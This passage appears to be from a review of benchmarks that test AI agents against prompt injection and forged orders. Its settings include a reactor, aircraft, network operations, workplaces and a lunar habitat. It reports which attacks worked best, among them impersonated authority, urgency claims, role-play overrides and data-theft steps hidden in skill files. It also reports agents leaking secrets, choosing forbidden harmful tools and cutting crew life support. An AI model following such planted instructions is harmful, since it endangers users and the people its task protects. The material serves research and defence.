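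The results for the guardrails are similar. Averaged over the configurations, the guardrails lowered GPT-5.4-mini's rate by 6.9 points and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's by 2.1. Lee and colleagues think this may be because the guardrails act on formal requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 more often wrote its harmful decisions in ordinary prose. That is plausible, but a rise of 2.1 points could easily be due to chance, so the only thing to explain may be why the guardrails didn't help. Lee and colleagues describe the largest effects in single configurations as provisional because they used only one random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) for each model.

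### What a single setting can reveal

NRT-Bench is better suited to finding how agents give in under sustained pressure. Lee and colleagues sort the attacks into four families: impersonating an authority, claiming urgency, escalating gradually, and trying to extract hidden information. With fresh attacks, impersonation succeeded most often against both GPT-5.4-mini (37.8 per cent) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (54.2 per cent), and extraction succeeded least often (9.0 and 10.6 per cent). In the replay, impersonation again succeeded most often against these two models, but urgency was more successful against Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Someone testing a warehouse agent therefore has good reason to start with forged authority.

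The study doesn't show whether the reactor setting contributed to these failures, because Lee and colleagues ran no version in another setting, such as a warehouse or a bank. The models might have given in to impostors more often there, less often, or equally often. Even for real control rooms, the results are only suggestive. The simulator is abstract and text-based, and its designers say that it tests how a team of agents copes with attack, not reactor physics. They also developed some of the recorded attacks against one particular defender, so the replay may be harder for that model than for the others.

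### Cockpits, computer networks and power grids

As with the reactor, results vary widely within a single aviation setting. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in two simulated light aircraft, with no attacker. The model works the switches while a human captain flies, and the simulator checks the model's actions against 259 safety rules drawn from the aircraft's handbooks. Models completed the whole procedure without breaking a rule in 12.3 to 72.6 per cent of runs. The share of runs with no violation was much higher, from 77 to 99.5 per cent, because a model can avoid violations by doing too little.

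The models were also inconsistent. Each model attempted every task three times, and in 30.6 per cent of model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A benchmark that ran each task once would have recorded many of these pairs as clear successes or failures.

The kind of emergency also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best overall score, succeeded in all its attempts at an engine fire in the single-engine Cessna but in only 8.3 per cent of its attempts at one in the twin-engine Piper. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a lower overall score but succeeded in 66.7 per cent of its attempts at the Piper fire. All 12 models did better at engine fires in the Cessna and at alternator failures in the Piper. Yuan and colleagues don't conclude from the fire results that Pipers are harder for language models, because the procedures, situations and number of tasks also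 differ between the aircraft.

Some failures occurred because the models didn't know the aircraft. Yuan and colleagues examined the reasoning of four models and found that three had closed a cooling flap on the Piper's burning engine to starve the fire of air, although the handbook procedure is to open it. If an attacker had been sending forged messages, the same mistake would have looked like successful manipulation. This is the irrelevant variance that Messick warned about, and runs without an attacker are the simplest way to detect it.

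*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) gave three small, older open models routine network operations jobs, with an attacker's instructions hidden in the tickets, alerts and logs they had to read. Each model chose one action per job, so the benchmark tests single decisions rather than long sessions. The models chose an unsafe action in 82.5 per cent of 240 attack cases. Blunt instructions worked 67.5 per cent of the time, and false claims of approval, urgency or authority worked 97.5 per cent.

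Adding a few sentences of safety prompt reduced the overall rate by 57 points, to 25.6 per cent, with the setting unchanged. The prompt was a form of channel framing, since it told the models that such documents were untrusted and that major changes needed verified approval. The rate fell more for Llama 3.1, from 59 to 4 per cent, than for Qwen2.5, from 96 to 64 per cent.

Shayoni and colleagues also included ten properly approved major changes. All three models carried these out with or without the safety prompt, so the prompt's benefit didn't come from refusing major changes in general. A cruder defence, which blocked the tool for all major changes, cut the attack rate to 5 per cent but also stopped every approved change.

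Newer models can do much better in a simulation of this kind. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) fed false sensor data to three Claude 5.5 models in a simulated power grid. The models caused no voltage violations in 174 unsafe requests, but they released only 68 to 76 per cent of the power that was safe to release.

The two studies used different models, attacks and definitions of harm, so their results don't show that models guard power grids better than computer networks.

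## Benchmarks that compare the same models across several domains

In five other studies, researchers tested the same models in several domains, so differences between models can't explain a gap between domains. None of the studies included a domain swap. Each domain had its own tasks, and often its own tools, attacks and kinds of harm. Only two of the five used prompt injection, but the other three help show how these differences can affect a score.

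### Forbidden requests in six workplaces

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models as assistants in drug safety, finance, education, human resources, law and DevOps (keeping a company's software and servers running). A user playing the attacker asked for data that the assistant had no permission to open, such as patients' records or production passwords. The attacker used seven kinds of request, including a false claim of authority, an invented emergency and an order to play an "evil confidant" who ignores the rules. Cartagena and Teixeira adapted each kind to every domain, so the user might claim to be a director of the US drug regulator in one and a senior partner at a law firm in another.

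An agent passed if it never attempted a forbidden tool call. A program checked this, with no language model as judge. Here are the percentages of runs that each model passed with a plain system prompt, and the averages when the prompt also included safety instructions:

| Domain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM-4.7 | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Kimi K2.5 | Average, plain prompt | Average, safety prompt |
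|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety | 90 | 15 | 29 | 16 | 22 | 28 | 33 | 77 |
| Finance | 80 | 18 | 9 | 26 | 43 | 21 | 33 | 63 |
| Education | 67 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 19 | 13 | 20 | 52 |
| Human resources | 98 | 33 | 51 | 48 | 50 | 57 | 56 | 79 |
| Law | 94 | 43 | 41 | 44 | 47 | 54 | 54 | 70 |
| DevOps | 49 | 5 | 11 | 38 | 17 | 7 | 21 | 46 |

With the plain prompt, human resources and law were the two safest domains for all six models, and education or DevOps was always the least safe. The models came from six developers, so the agreement suggests that something in the scenarios themselves made some requests easier to resist. Stakes alone don't seem to explain the pattern, because the models protected salaries better than production passwords, which could easily do more damage if leaked. This comparison is rough because Cartagena and Teixeira didn't rate the stakes.

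Cartagena and Teixeira also write that no model reverses the order of difficulty, but in their figures GPT-5.2 does. The average pass rate was lower in DevOps than in drug safety, but GPT-5.2 passed 38 per cent of its DevOps runs and only 16 per cent of its drug safety runs.

The domains also affected some models much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a forbidden call in 2 per cent of human resources runs and 51 per cent of DevOps runs, while GPT-5.2 went from 52 to 62 per cent. In log-odds, the increases were about 3.9 for Claude and 0.4 for GPT-5.2, so model and domain interact whether the change is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Claude still ranked first in every domain, but the order of the other models changed. GLM-4.7, for example, was second in drug safety and last in finance.

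Some of these changes may be due to chance. Each figure for a single model comes from about 126 runs, but these use only 14 prompts (seven requests in two wordings), each repeated nine times. The models ran at a low randomness setting, so repeats of the same prompt probably tended to agree. If their outcomes correlated at 0.5, the 126 runs would provide about as much information as 25 independent ones. Claude's 49-point gap between human resources and DevOps would still be too large to attribute to chance, but GLM-4.7's one-point lead over Kimi K2.5 in drug safety is too small to show a difference between the models.

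The safety prompt added three sentences instructing the agent to verify that an action was authorised, to leave sensitive personal data alone without explicit permission, and to explain a refusal instead of calling tools. The average pass rate rose in every domain, but by 44 points in drug safety and only 16 in law, so drug safety went from well behind law to 7 points ahead. If one team had tested drug safety with the safety prompt and another had tested law with the plain one, drug safety would have looked 23 points safer. A third prompt urged the agent to call tools proactively, and GPT-5.2's pass rate in DevOps fell from 38 to 3 per cent.

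An agent can also pass without calling any tools. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called no tools in 74 per cent of runs, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2. In runs with at least one tool call, the models' pass rates ranged from only 11 to 24 per cent. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement.

That may be too harsh. An agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request often has no reason to call a tool, so excluding runs without tool calls also excludes many of its correct refusals. Claude's behaviour on legitimate tasks would help settle this. The study included such tasks, but Cartagena and Teixeira used them to measure the scoring's false alarm rate (3.8 per cent), not whether the agents completed them.

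The scoring rule differed between domains. In four, any call to a sensitive tool counted as a violation. In drug safety and DevOps, the program also checked what data the agent requested, so an agent could call the tool for permitted data and still pass. This should have raised the pass rates in those two domains, which makes the low rate in DevOps more striking.

The results for law also depend on whether researchers score words or actions. An agent sometimes refused in its final reply after it had already attempted the forbidden tool call. With the safety prompt, this happened 219 times, 108 of them in law. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that the language of privilege and confidentiality triggers refusals in text without stopping the calls. If they are right, a test that scores only the replies would make legal assistants look safer than they are. Some of these agents may have looked at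 the data and then decided not to pass it on, which is less serious than leaking it.

The legal vocabulary may also have affected the analysis. A keyword program that sorted the failed runs by type classed 629 of 636 legal failures as cases in which the agent recognised the risk and went ahead anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira warn that the program may partly have been picking up words such as "privilege", which occur in legal work whether or not an agent has noticed a risk.

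### Planted instructions in five workplaces

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection in software engineering, finance, healthcare administration, law and DevOps. Its main experiment used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can read a user's files and email, run programs and fetch web pages. Each domain had 24 attacks, with eight each in web pages, emails and *skill files*, which are documents that tell an agent how to do a kind of task. The mix of harmful actions was also similar across domains, so one domain couldn't look more dangerous just because it had more email attacks or more attempts to steal data.

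The overall attack success rate ranged from 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75 per cent for GPT-5.1. Attacks succeeded least often in law and most often in DevOps, which Wei and colleagues call nearly twice as exploitable as law. Sonnet 4.6 was the safest model in all five domains and GPT-5.1 the most vulnerable, which is some evidence that a large difference between models can carry over from one domain to another. Smaller differences are hard to detect because each model faced only 24 cases per domain, so a rate near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

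Models also did much better in law than in DevOps when users in Cartagena and Teixeira's study asked for forbidden data, although that study used different attacks and mostly different models. The two studies share four roughly similar domains if drug safety counts as healthcare. In both studies, models were safest in law and least safe in DevOps among these four (with the plain prompt, in Cartagena and Teixeira's case). Two unrelated rankings of four domains would have the same first and last domains about one time in twelve, so the match is suggestive but could be luck.

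Wei and colleagues think the rules protecting communication between lawyers and clients made the agents more careful in law. For DevOps, they point to the urgency of fixing a broken system and the agent's legitimate need to share details of the company's servers. That need has more to do with the task than the subject. Someone writing a report on a server failure has to include technical details, so an attacker's request for one more looks like part of the job. An agent writing a report on a refrigeration failure in a cold store might be just as easy to fool.

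Two smaller experiments within DevOps show how much a scenario's details can matter. In eight cases, each with five secret values to steal, Sonnet 4.6 put all 40 values into its output. When the researchers replaced the colleagues' names with job titles such as "the incident commander", it leaked only 19. Wei and colleagues believe that the names let the agent match the sender of a forged email to someone named in the files.

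They also compared three web attacks with the same delivery and visual style. Sonnet 4.6 recognised the two that told it to update a record, though it repeated the attacker's value in one of its warnings. It accepted the third, which only reported a false discrepancy between two records. With two orders and one report, this is weak evidence that phrasing made the difference. But it suggests that a benchmark could create a domain effect by accident if its law attacks were phrased as orders and its DevOps attacks as findings.

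The attacks could also have differed in quality across domains. Wei and colleagues developed them by trial and error, and went through 23 versions of their web attacks before finding a strategy that worked. A domain where they happened to find better attacks would look more vulnerable, even if the agents were equally careful in every domain.

### Stakes and tool names in tests without an attacker

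In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from records of earlier cases. For one experiment, they wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent three past successes and three past failures, followed by a new request. The prompts were similar in all four domains, apart from the agent's role and the criteria for success.

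With these memories, leading models often copied whatever had scored well before, even when it harmed the user or the business. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 60 per cent of cases. In one medical case, Gemini reassured somebody who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the memories, none of the seven models took an unsafe action.

Comparing these four domains could provide very little direct evidence that high stakes trigger agents' safety training, even if agents took fewer unsafe actions in medicine and finance than in service and sales. The domains have only ten cases each on average, and they differ in their tasks as well as their stakes. For example, an agent might leave a gunshot wound untreated less often than it issues an unnecessary refund simply because the first mistake is more obvious.

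The scoring could also have favoured some domains. Shao and colleagues used a human judge and a language model judge, and the language model's instructions gave examples of bad decisions in service and finance but none in medicine or sales. To test the effect of stakes, they would have needed trivial and serious versions of the same case within each domain. They would also have needed a measure of what the safety training covered, because a clear effect of stakes could come from something other than that training, such as general reasoning about consequences.

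*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) separated vocabulary from stakes more cleanly. It tested whether agents would use dangerous tools in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and *self-proliferation*, meaning an AI system's attempts to copy itself, gain resources or escape control. There was no outside attacker, and each agent had a job to finish and two tools supposedly able to do it. The safe tool always returned an error. The harmful tool worked, but the agent's instructions forbade using it and described the damage it would do. The researchers then sent messages that increasingly pressured the agent to finish, for example by setting deadlines or cutting resources.

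The models chose harmful tools more often in some of the four domains than in others, and the pattern across domains changed when the harmful tools were given harmless-sounding names. In one example, a name that began with "force privilege escalation" became one that began with "enable direct log access", while the tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same. Across the benchmark, this renaming raised the rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful option from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent.

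Because the consequences of using the tool were fixed, lower stakes can't explain the increase. It suggests that a domain full of alarming tool names could look safer than an equally dangerous domain with milder names. Sehwag and colleagues identify o4-mini as one of the models most sensitive to names, so the effect on other models may be much smaller. The result also doesn't show how a name would affect an agent's response to a forged order, since the agent here chose the shortcut itself.

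### Web pages and coding files

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) found a much larger contrast between agents that use websites and agents that write code. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in both domains.

For the browser tests, Saban built simulated websites and gave the agents multi-step tasks, such as submitting a request for leave. The attacks appeared in places such as banners, pop-ups, hidden text and altered form labels. Saban wrote them by hand, drawing partly on earlier papers that described successful attacks but mostly did not publish their exact wording. A program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted, such as typing a marked piece of data or opening a marked address.

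None of the 140 episodes in the main count ended in a successful attack, which gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 2.6 per cent for the two models together. Saban's counts for each stage of the work imply that 82 of these episodes used Sonnet 4.6 and 58 used GPT-5.4. The separate upper bounds are therefore higher, at about 4 and 6 per cent. (Four of the 140 episodes contained no attack, but leaving them out hardly changes the bounds.)

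Saban also excluded a banking task because the account balance stored in the scoring program was out of date. Each model had failed this task once, when a banner falsely announced that the task was complete and the agent stopped without reporting the balance. The outdated balance affected whether the agent seemed to complete the task, but not whether it obeyed the banner, so the two failures probably belong in the count. Including them gives a rate that is still low, at 2 successful attacks in 158 episodes, or 1.3 per cent, with an upper bound of 4.5 per cent.

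The agents' resistance didn't seem to depend on a warning in the system prompt. Sonnet 4.6 followed no attacks in 24 episodes under four prompts, one of which told it to follow any instructions on the page. Saban infers that the resistance comes from the model's training. This is plausible, but each prompt was tested in only about six episodes, so even a true attack success rate of 40 per cent under the riskiest prompt could have gone unnoticed. Another 100 episodes with an automated attacker produced no successes, though the attacker had at most five tries at each combination of task and starting text.

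The coding tests used malicious skill files. A developer would ask the agent for something ordinary, such as saving and publishing recent changes to a program, and the skill file would lead the agent to send passwords or code to the attacker. These were the results:

| Model | Web attacks | Strongest coding attack | All reported coding attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 82 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 120 (33.3%) |
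| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 58 | 79 of 100 (79%) | 227 of 340 (66.8%) |

The averages cover three attack methods for Sonnet 4.6 and six for GPT-5.4, out of more than 50 that Saban released. A different selection could have produced quite different averages.

They also hide how much the results depended on the attack method. All 40 successes against Sonnet 4.6 came from one method, a long checklist of routine steps with a script for stealing data buried in it. The other two methods failed in all 80 of their runs, so Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent without any change of domain. One of those two, which presents the attacker's server as a place to back up the code, was the strongest method against GPT-5.4, succeeding about four times in five.

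Saban attributes the gap between browser and coding results to uneven safety training. Researchers have published many tests of attacks on browser agents, and developers have presumably trained their models to resist similar attacks. Malicious skill files have received less attention. In Anthropic's browser tests, the attack success rate fell from 49.36 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Saban argues that this improvement did not extend to coding.

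The comparison can't establish that, because Saban gives no coding result for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 may have become better or worse at resisting coding attacks, or stayed the same. If Sonnet 4.5 had fallen for all three methods every time, Sonnet 4.6's average of 33.3 per cent would be a large improvement. Saban also had no direct evidence of what either developer's training contained.

The browser and coding tests also differed in more than the surface, although Saban writes that only the surface changed. The browser attacks were mostly short notices or changes to a page, while the attack that always worked on Sonnet 4.6 was a detailed work procedure. The attackers' goals and the agents' tasks were different too. A program scored the browser tests, while a language model judged the coding tests. In a small sample, people agreed with that judge at least 90 per cent of the time, so scoring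 alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the other differences might.

One important difference is how much an agent should trust the source. A skill file exists to give the agent instructions, whereas a banner on a web page usually shouldn't give it any. Saban replies to this objection that an untrusted third party wrote the text in both cases, and adds that if the two surfaces really are so different, that is more reason to report their results separately. This is a good argument for separate reporting, but it doesn't support the training explanation, because a model trained equally on both surfaces might still be easier to fool through the one whose instructions it normally has to follow.

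Wei and colleagues' results suggest the same. In their five workplaces, Sonnet 4.6 gave in to 55 per cent of attacks through skill files and 20 per cent of those through web pages. The subject matter was the same for both surfaces, although the attack texts again differed. Web attacks can therefore work on Sonnet 4.6, even though Saban recorded a success rate of zero.

Saban also found a hint of this in a separate test using pages from an existing benchmark. The agents began doing what the attacker wanted in 1 of 30 episodes with pop-ups and 5 of 20 with malicious text in emails and chat messages. In most of these cases, a login page stopped the agent before it could send anything, so the attack was not completed. Still, the results suggest that browser attacks are not a solved problem, even for these two models.

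A fairer test of the surface would place the same request to upload a file of passwords on a web page and in a skill file, with the same coding job for the agent and the same program to detect the upload. Any remaining gap could still arise because skill files deserve more trust than web pages. To show that training caused the gap, researchers would also need to compare one model before and after training on browser attacks. If Saban is right, that training should make web attacks succeed much less often but have little effect on the same attacks in skill files.

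Saban calls the finding "domain-conditioned" safety, but browser pages and coding files differ mainly as attack surfaces. The websites covered several subjects, including human resources, shopping and email, and the attack success rate in the main count was zero for all of them. Subject matter could still affect how vulnerable an agent is, but attacks that always fail can't be used to compare settings.

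### Which features changed together

In each of these studies, several other features changed along with the domain. The table lists these features and the conclusion that holds despite them.

| Study | What changed with the domain | What the results still support |
|---|---|---|
| Cartagena and Teixeira | data, tools, agent's role, details of each request, part of the scoring rule | models attempt forbidden calls more often in some of these workplaces than in others |
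| Wei and colleagues | files, colleagues, agent's role, kind of harm, attack text | the safest and most vulnerable models were the same in all five workplaces |
| Shao and colleagues | task, agent's role, past cases, what counts as unsafe | misleading memories can cause unsafe actions |
| Sehwag and colleagues | workplace, agent's role, tools, kind of danger | tool names alone can change a model's choices |
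| Saban | attack surface, attack text, attacker's goal, task, scoring | resisting one set of web attacks does not guarantee resistance to coding attacks |

The warehouse company can't rely on a low score in one domain to hold in another. A large lead over other models is somewhat more likely to carry over, since one Claude model or another came first in every domain of the two studies that compared models by workplace. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead may partly reflect a reluctance to use tools, and the company would have to check for that if it needs its agent to adjust the refrigeration.

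None of the five studies included a nuclear plant or an aircraft among its domains, so none ran the same attack in matched nuclear and aviation versions. The simulated control room and light aircraft described earlier can't replace such a test because the aircraft benchmark had no attacker. Cartagena and Teixeira's seven requests would be a reasonable starting point because they already keep the basic trick the same across workplaces, but researchers would still have to match everything else.

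## An experiment that changes the stakes and keeps the form of the attack

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) kept the workplace fixed while changing how much harm the agent could do, which none of those five studies did. The agent runs the life support for four astronauts in a simulated habitat on the Moon. In some runs the attacker wants it to turn the life support off, and in others only to skip a redundant check. Words like "oxygen" and "crew" surround both requests, so alarming vocabulary can't easily explain a difference in how agents respond to them. If agents take more care when lives are at stake, they should refuse the lethal request more often.

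### Inside the habitat

The habitat is simulated with a modified version of BioSim, an open-source life-support simulator that grew out of research at NASA. The simulation runs on its own for a day, and then the agent takes over for up to 24 watches of four simulated hours each. On each watch, the agent reads the state of the habitat, inspects equipment, reads a communications link and writes a report. Its system prompt gives it the standing duty of keeping the four crew members alive and able to work.

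For the first six watches, the link carries only truthful data about the habitat. From the seventh, a message from the attacker follows the data. The attacker can only argue that the agent's duty no longer applies, and can't falsify a sensor, touch the equipment or change the system prompt. In one version the attacker claims that the habitat is just a rehearsal, and in another that a different station has taken over responsibility for the crew. An agent that gives in keeps receiving true readings as the air gets worse, and it can switch the equipment back on at any time.

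A *shutdown* is a command that cuts power to any of three life-support units, two that remove carbon dioxide and one that makes oxygen. Habdank recorded whether the agent issued a shutdown, whether one was in effect at the end of at least one watch, and whether one was in effect when the episode ended. Deaths would have been a poor measure because crew members occasionally die at random in the simulator. One to three people died in 19 of the 590 full-length episodes without a shutdown. No agent issued a shutdown in 38 full-length episodes without an attack.

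To give the agent a harmless duty to abandon in the matched control, Habdank added a short procedure to the system prompt that tells the agent to read the link twice on each watch and compare the results. The second reading always returns the same data, so skipping it affects nothing. The control attack uses the same persuasive template as the lethal one, but with only the claim that the second reading is no longer necessary.

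The system prompt also described the source of the attacker's message in one of four ways:

- *trusted*: the agent's own commission, which it should treat as its assignment
- *peer*: a communication from a peer
- *untrusted*: text of unverified origin that is not an order
- *unlabeled*: additional text whose status the agent must judge for itself

Habdank ran 893 episodes with eleven model versions from three developers, and kept 720 episodes from ten of the versions. An automated reviewer, itself a version of Grok 4.7, removed the other 173 for technical faults. The removals probably didn't distort the results much, because only 31 of the removed episodes had reached the attack, and including them would add six shutdowns. In 35 of the retained episodes, the whole crew died while the agent kept life support off.

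### Lethal and harmless requests compared

Habdank compared the two attacks in 23 conditions, each pairing one model version with one description of the source. The table groups the conditions by outcome. An agent counts as giving in to the lethal request if a shutdown was in force at the end of at least one watch, and as giving in to the harmless request if it read the link only once on at least one watch.

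| Conditions | Gave in to lethal request | Gave in to harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attack ever succeeded (10 conditions) | 0 of 66 | 0 of 65 |
| Both attacks always succeeded (2 conditions) | 14 of 14 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6, trusted framing (3 conditions) | 13 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| The other 8 conditions | 11 of 82 | 10 of 81 |
| All 23 conditions | 38 of 179 | 30 of 178 |

No model refused the lethal request significantly more often than the harmless one under any framing. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of three GPT-5.6 variants, showed the largest difference in that direction, under the unlabeled framing. It complied with the lethal request in none of six episodes, but skipped the check in three of the five episodes with the harmless request. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 per cent of the time.

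Twelve of the 23 conditions, those in the first two rows, can't show whether stakes matter. Claude Sonnet 5 refused both requests every time. It may have refused to protect the crew, or because it doesn't let any message on the link change its duties, and both counts would be zero either way. Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 under the trusted framing complied with both requests every time, so their counts can't show a preference either. A preference for protecting the crew shows up only if at least one of the attacks works some of the time.

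Under the trusted framing, GPT-5.6 complied with the lethal request more often than the harmless one, the opposite of what we would expect if it were protecting the crew. Its agents had life support off at the end of a watch in 13 of 17 episodes but skipped the check in only 5 of 17. A gap of that size would arise by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time, but Habdank examined roughly 100 such comparisons, so one or two gaps like this would be expected by chance. The gap also comes almost entirely from two of the variants, Luna and Sol, which complied with the lethal request in 8 of 11 episodes and the harmless one in 1 of 11. Terra complied with the lethal request in 5 of 6 episodes and the harmless one in 4 of 6.

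Counting every shutdown command gives 16 of 17 against 5 of 17, a difference too large to attribute to the number of comparisons. But this count includes three shutdowns that the agent reversed within the same watch. The control has no equivalent, because the agent either reads the link a second time during the watch or doesn't.

Excluding GPT-5.6 under the trusted framing, the two attacks succeeded almost equally often, in 25 of 162 lethal episodes and 25 of 161 harmless ones. This tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because more than half of the successes on each side come from the two conditions in which Grok gave in to everything. In the informative conditions, the attacks succeeded in 11 of 82 lethal episodes and 10 of 81 harmless ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −9 to +11 percentage points, ignoring any differences between the conditions,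 so the lethal request could be much harder or much easier to get past these models than the harmless one.

### What happened after the shutdown

GPT-5.6 looks much less reckless later in the episode. Under the trusted framing, only 1 of its 17 lethal episodes ended with life support off, because the agents usually turned the equipment back on. In total, GPT-5.6 issued a shutdown in 48 lethal episodes and reversed itself at least once in 39 of them.

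The reversals seem to have been more common when the air was worse. When carbon dioxide readings were in the upper two thirds of the observed range, GPT-5.6 restored the equipment in 20 per cent of the watches that began with it off, compared with 7 per cent when readings were in the lowest third. These watches aren't independent, so the difference is only suggestive. Still, GPT-5.6 may respond to danger once the instruments show it, but not when the danger has to be predicted. That response would come too late where the first wrong command does irreversible damage.

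Grok agents restored life support in only 1 of 36 such episodes. Habdank also tried a hybrid attack that began like the lethal one and ended with the harmless request and an instruction to keep life support running. Grok agents still cut life support during the opening part. They restored it 17 times, always on the watch when the message told them to keep it on, so they were again obeying the same channel rather than showing caution.

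The agents that cut life support had information about the consequences. In 70 of the 90 lethal episodes with a shutdown, the agent acted before the message had named any equipment, so it had worked out the harmful step itself. Agents that refused often worked it out too. One running GPT-6 Astra wrote, "I will not shut down life support for the four living crew," after seeing only the opening of the attack. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, describes a similar gap between knowing and acting. Its agents refused to cause a harm when somebody stated it, but caused the same harm when the evidence for it was only on the screen.

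### Objections to the comparison

A fair test of the effect of stakes would use two attacks that ask for different things but are otherwise equally persuasive. The paper acknowledges that Habdank's attacks did not meet this condition.

The agent could check the harmless claim against its system prompt, which contradicts the message that the second reading is out of date. It usually could not check the lethal claim. For example, nothing it can look up contradicts a message that another station now looks after the crew. Habdank replies that the instruments offer some evidence, since another station's actions would show up in the habitat. That evidence helps with some of the stories but not with the rehearsal, where the readings would be the same whether or not the story was true.

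The lethal scripts also went through more development than the control scripts. Habdank worked through nine versions of a collection of about 20 scenarios, testing them mostly on Grok, and kept those that most often produced shutdowns. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested how much wording could matter by keeping the attacker's goal fixed and changing only the phrasing of the planted text. Against the older model GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate ranged from 25 per cent for a plain instruction to 75 per cent for one that assigned the agent a new role. With 20 trials of each wording, Rashidi found no significant difference between any of them and a version that claimed authority. A direct comparison of the best and worst wordings would be significant, though picking the extremes exaggerates the gap.

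The peer framing was also unbalanced, because its system prompt said that messages from peers did not change the duty to read the link twice but did not say the same about keeping the crew alive. The trusted framing had neither statement, so this imbalance can't explain the GPT-5.6 result.

All three differences probably made the lethal attack easier to fall for. The uncheckable claims and more polished scripts could therefore explain GPT-5.6's apparent preference for the check over the crew. Any of the three could also have hidden some caution in other models. If danger to the crew made an agent more resistant but the lethal script was more persuasive, the two effects could cancel and produce a tie.

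Most conditions had between 5 and 22 episodes per attack, enough to detect only large differences, and Habdank chose all the statistical tests after seeing the data. The paper presents the GPT-5.6 result as a hypothesis for a larger study, which seems right. The experiment is better evidence against a strong effect of stakes. Grok 4.6 cut life support in all 15 of its lethal episodes under the trusted framing, so a threat to four lives does not reliably stop agents from obeying forged orders.

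### What the agent had been told about the source

Changing the description of the source had a far larger effect than changing the stakes. Here are the numbers of lethal episodes in which the agent issued a shutdown:

| Model | Trusted | Peer | Unlabeled | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 41 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original prompt | 16 of 16 | 10 of 20 | not run | 4 of 17 |
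| GPT-5.6, prompt with the extra check | 16 of 17 | 2 of 24 | 0 of 12 | not run |
| GPT-6, prompt with the extra check | 1 of 33 | not run | 0 of 24 | not run |

Claude Sonnet 5 issued no shutdown in 13 lethal episodes under three of the framings. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued a shutdown in 5 of 10 lethal episodes, but a configuration error makes its results hard to compare across framings.

The cleanest contrast is in Grok 4.7's results. The attack text was identical in the trusted and peer episodes, and only the system prompt's description of the channel and a matching header line above the message changed. The attack succeeded in all six trusted episodes and in none of the six peer episodes. Although the sample is small, a difference this extreme would occur by chance only about once in 460 experiments if the framing had no effect.

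The storyline mattered as well as the framing. Under the peer framing, Grok 4.6 kept life support off in all five episodes with one lethal storyline and in none of six with another. Habdank mostly gave Grok the rehearsal story and GPT the story about another station, because those had worked in early trials. The rows for different developers therefore aren't directly comparable. In an initial phase, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna did face the same three storylines, and both gave in most often under the trusted framing and least often under the untrusted one.

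The system prompt told the agent to treat the link as its assignment. Neither version of the prompt said whether a message on the link could change the duty to keep the crew alive, so the agent had two conflicting instructions. The trusted framing also gives the attacker a large advantage. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that under OpenAI's rules for its models, tool output has no authority to give instructions by default. Here the system prompt supplied that authority. But *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that a trusted label does not authorise every instruction the source contains, and that any delegated authority stays within the user's task and the governing policy. Cutting off four people's air is well outside the task of keeping them alive. The shutdowns are therefore real failures, but more because the agent did not limit a trusted source than because it did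 not spot an untrusted one.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Where You Inject Matters*. They planted the same text in different places and counted only the cases in which the agent had read it. On average, an agent running GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's documentation as when it was in the code or data files. Nobody had told the agent which files to trust, so the study varies the attack surface rather than the channel framing. The result suggests that agents have their own assumptions about which sources can give them instructions.

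Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with attacks aimed at office work, Slack, banking and travel. Across these four areas, attacks in web pages and reviews succeeded 55 to 64 per cent of the time, and attacks in emails 19 to 36 per cent. For that model, where the text appeared generally mattered more than which area the attack targeted. But the safest channels differed between models, so a company can't use one model's results to tell which of its channels will be safest with another.

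### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6

Under the trusted framing, with the same prompt and storyline, GPT-5.6 issued a shutdown in 16 of 17 episodes and GPT-6 in 1 of 33. The one GPT-6 agent that gave in had accepted that another station was responsible for the crew. It turned the equipment back on one watch later, after seeing the carbon dioxide rise.

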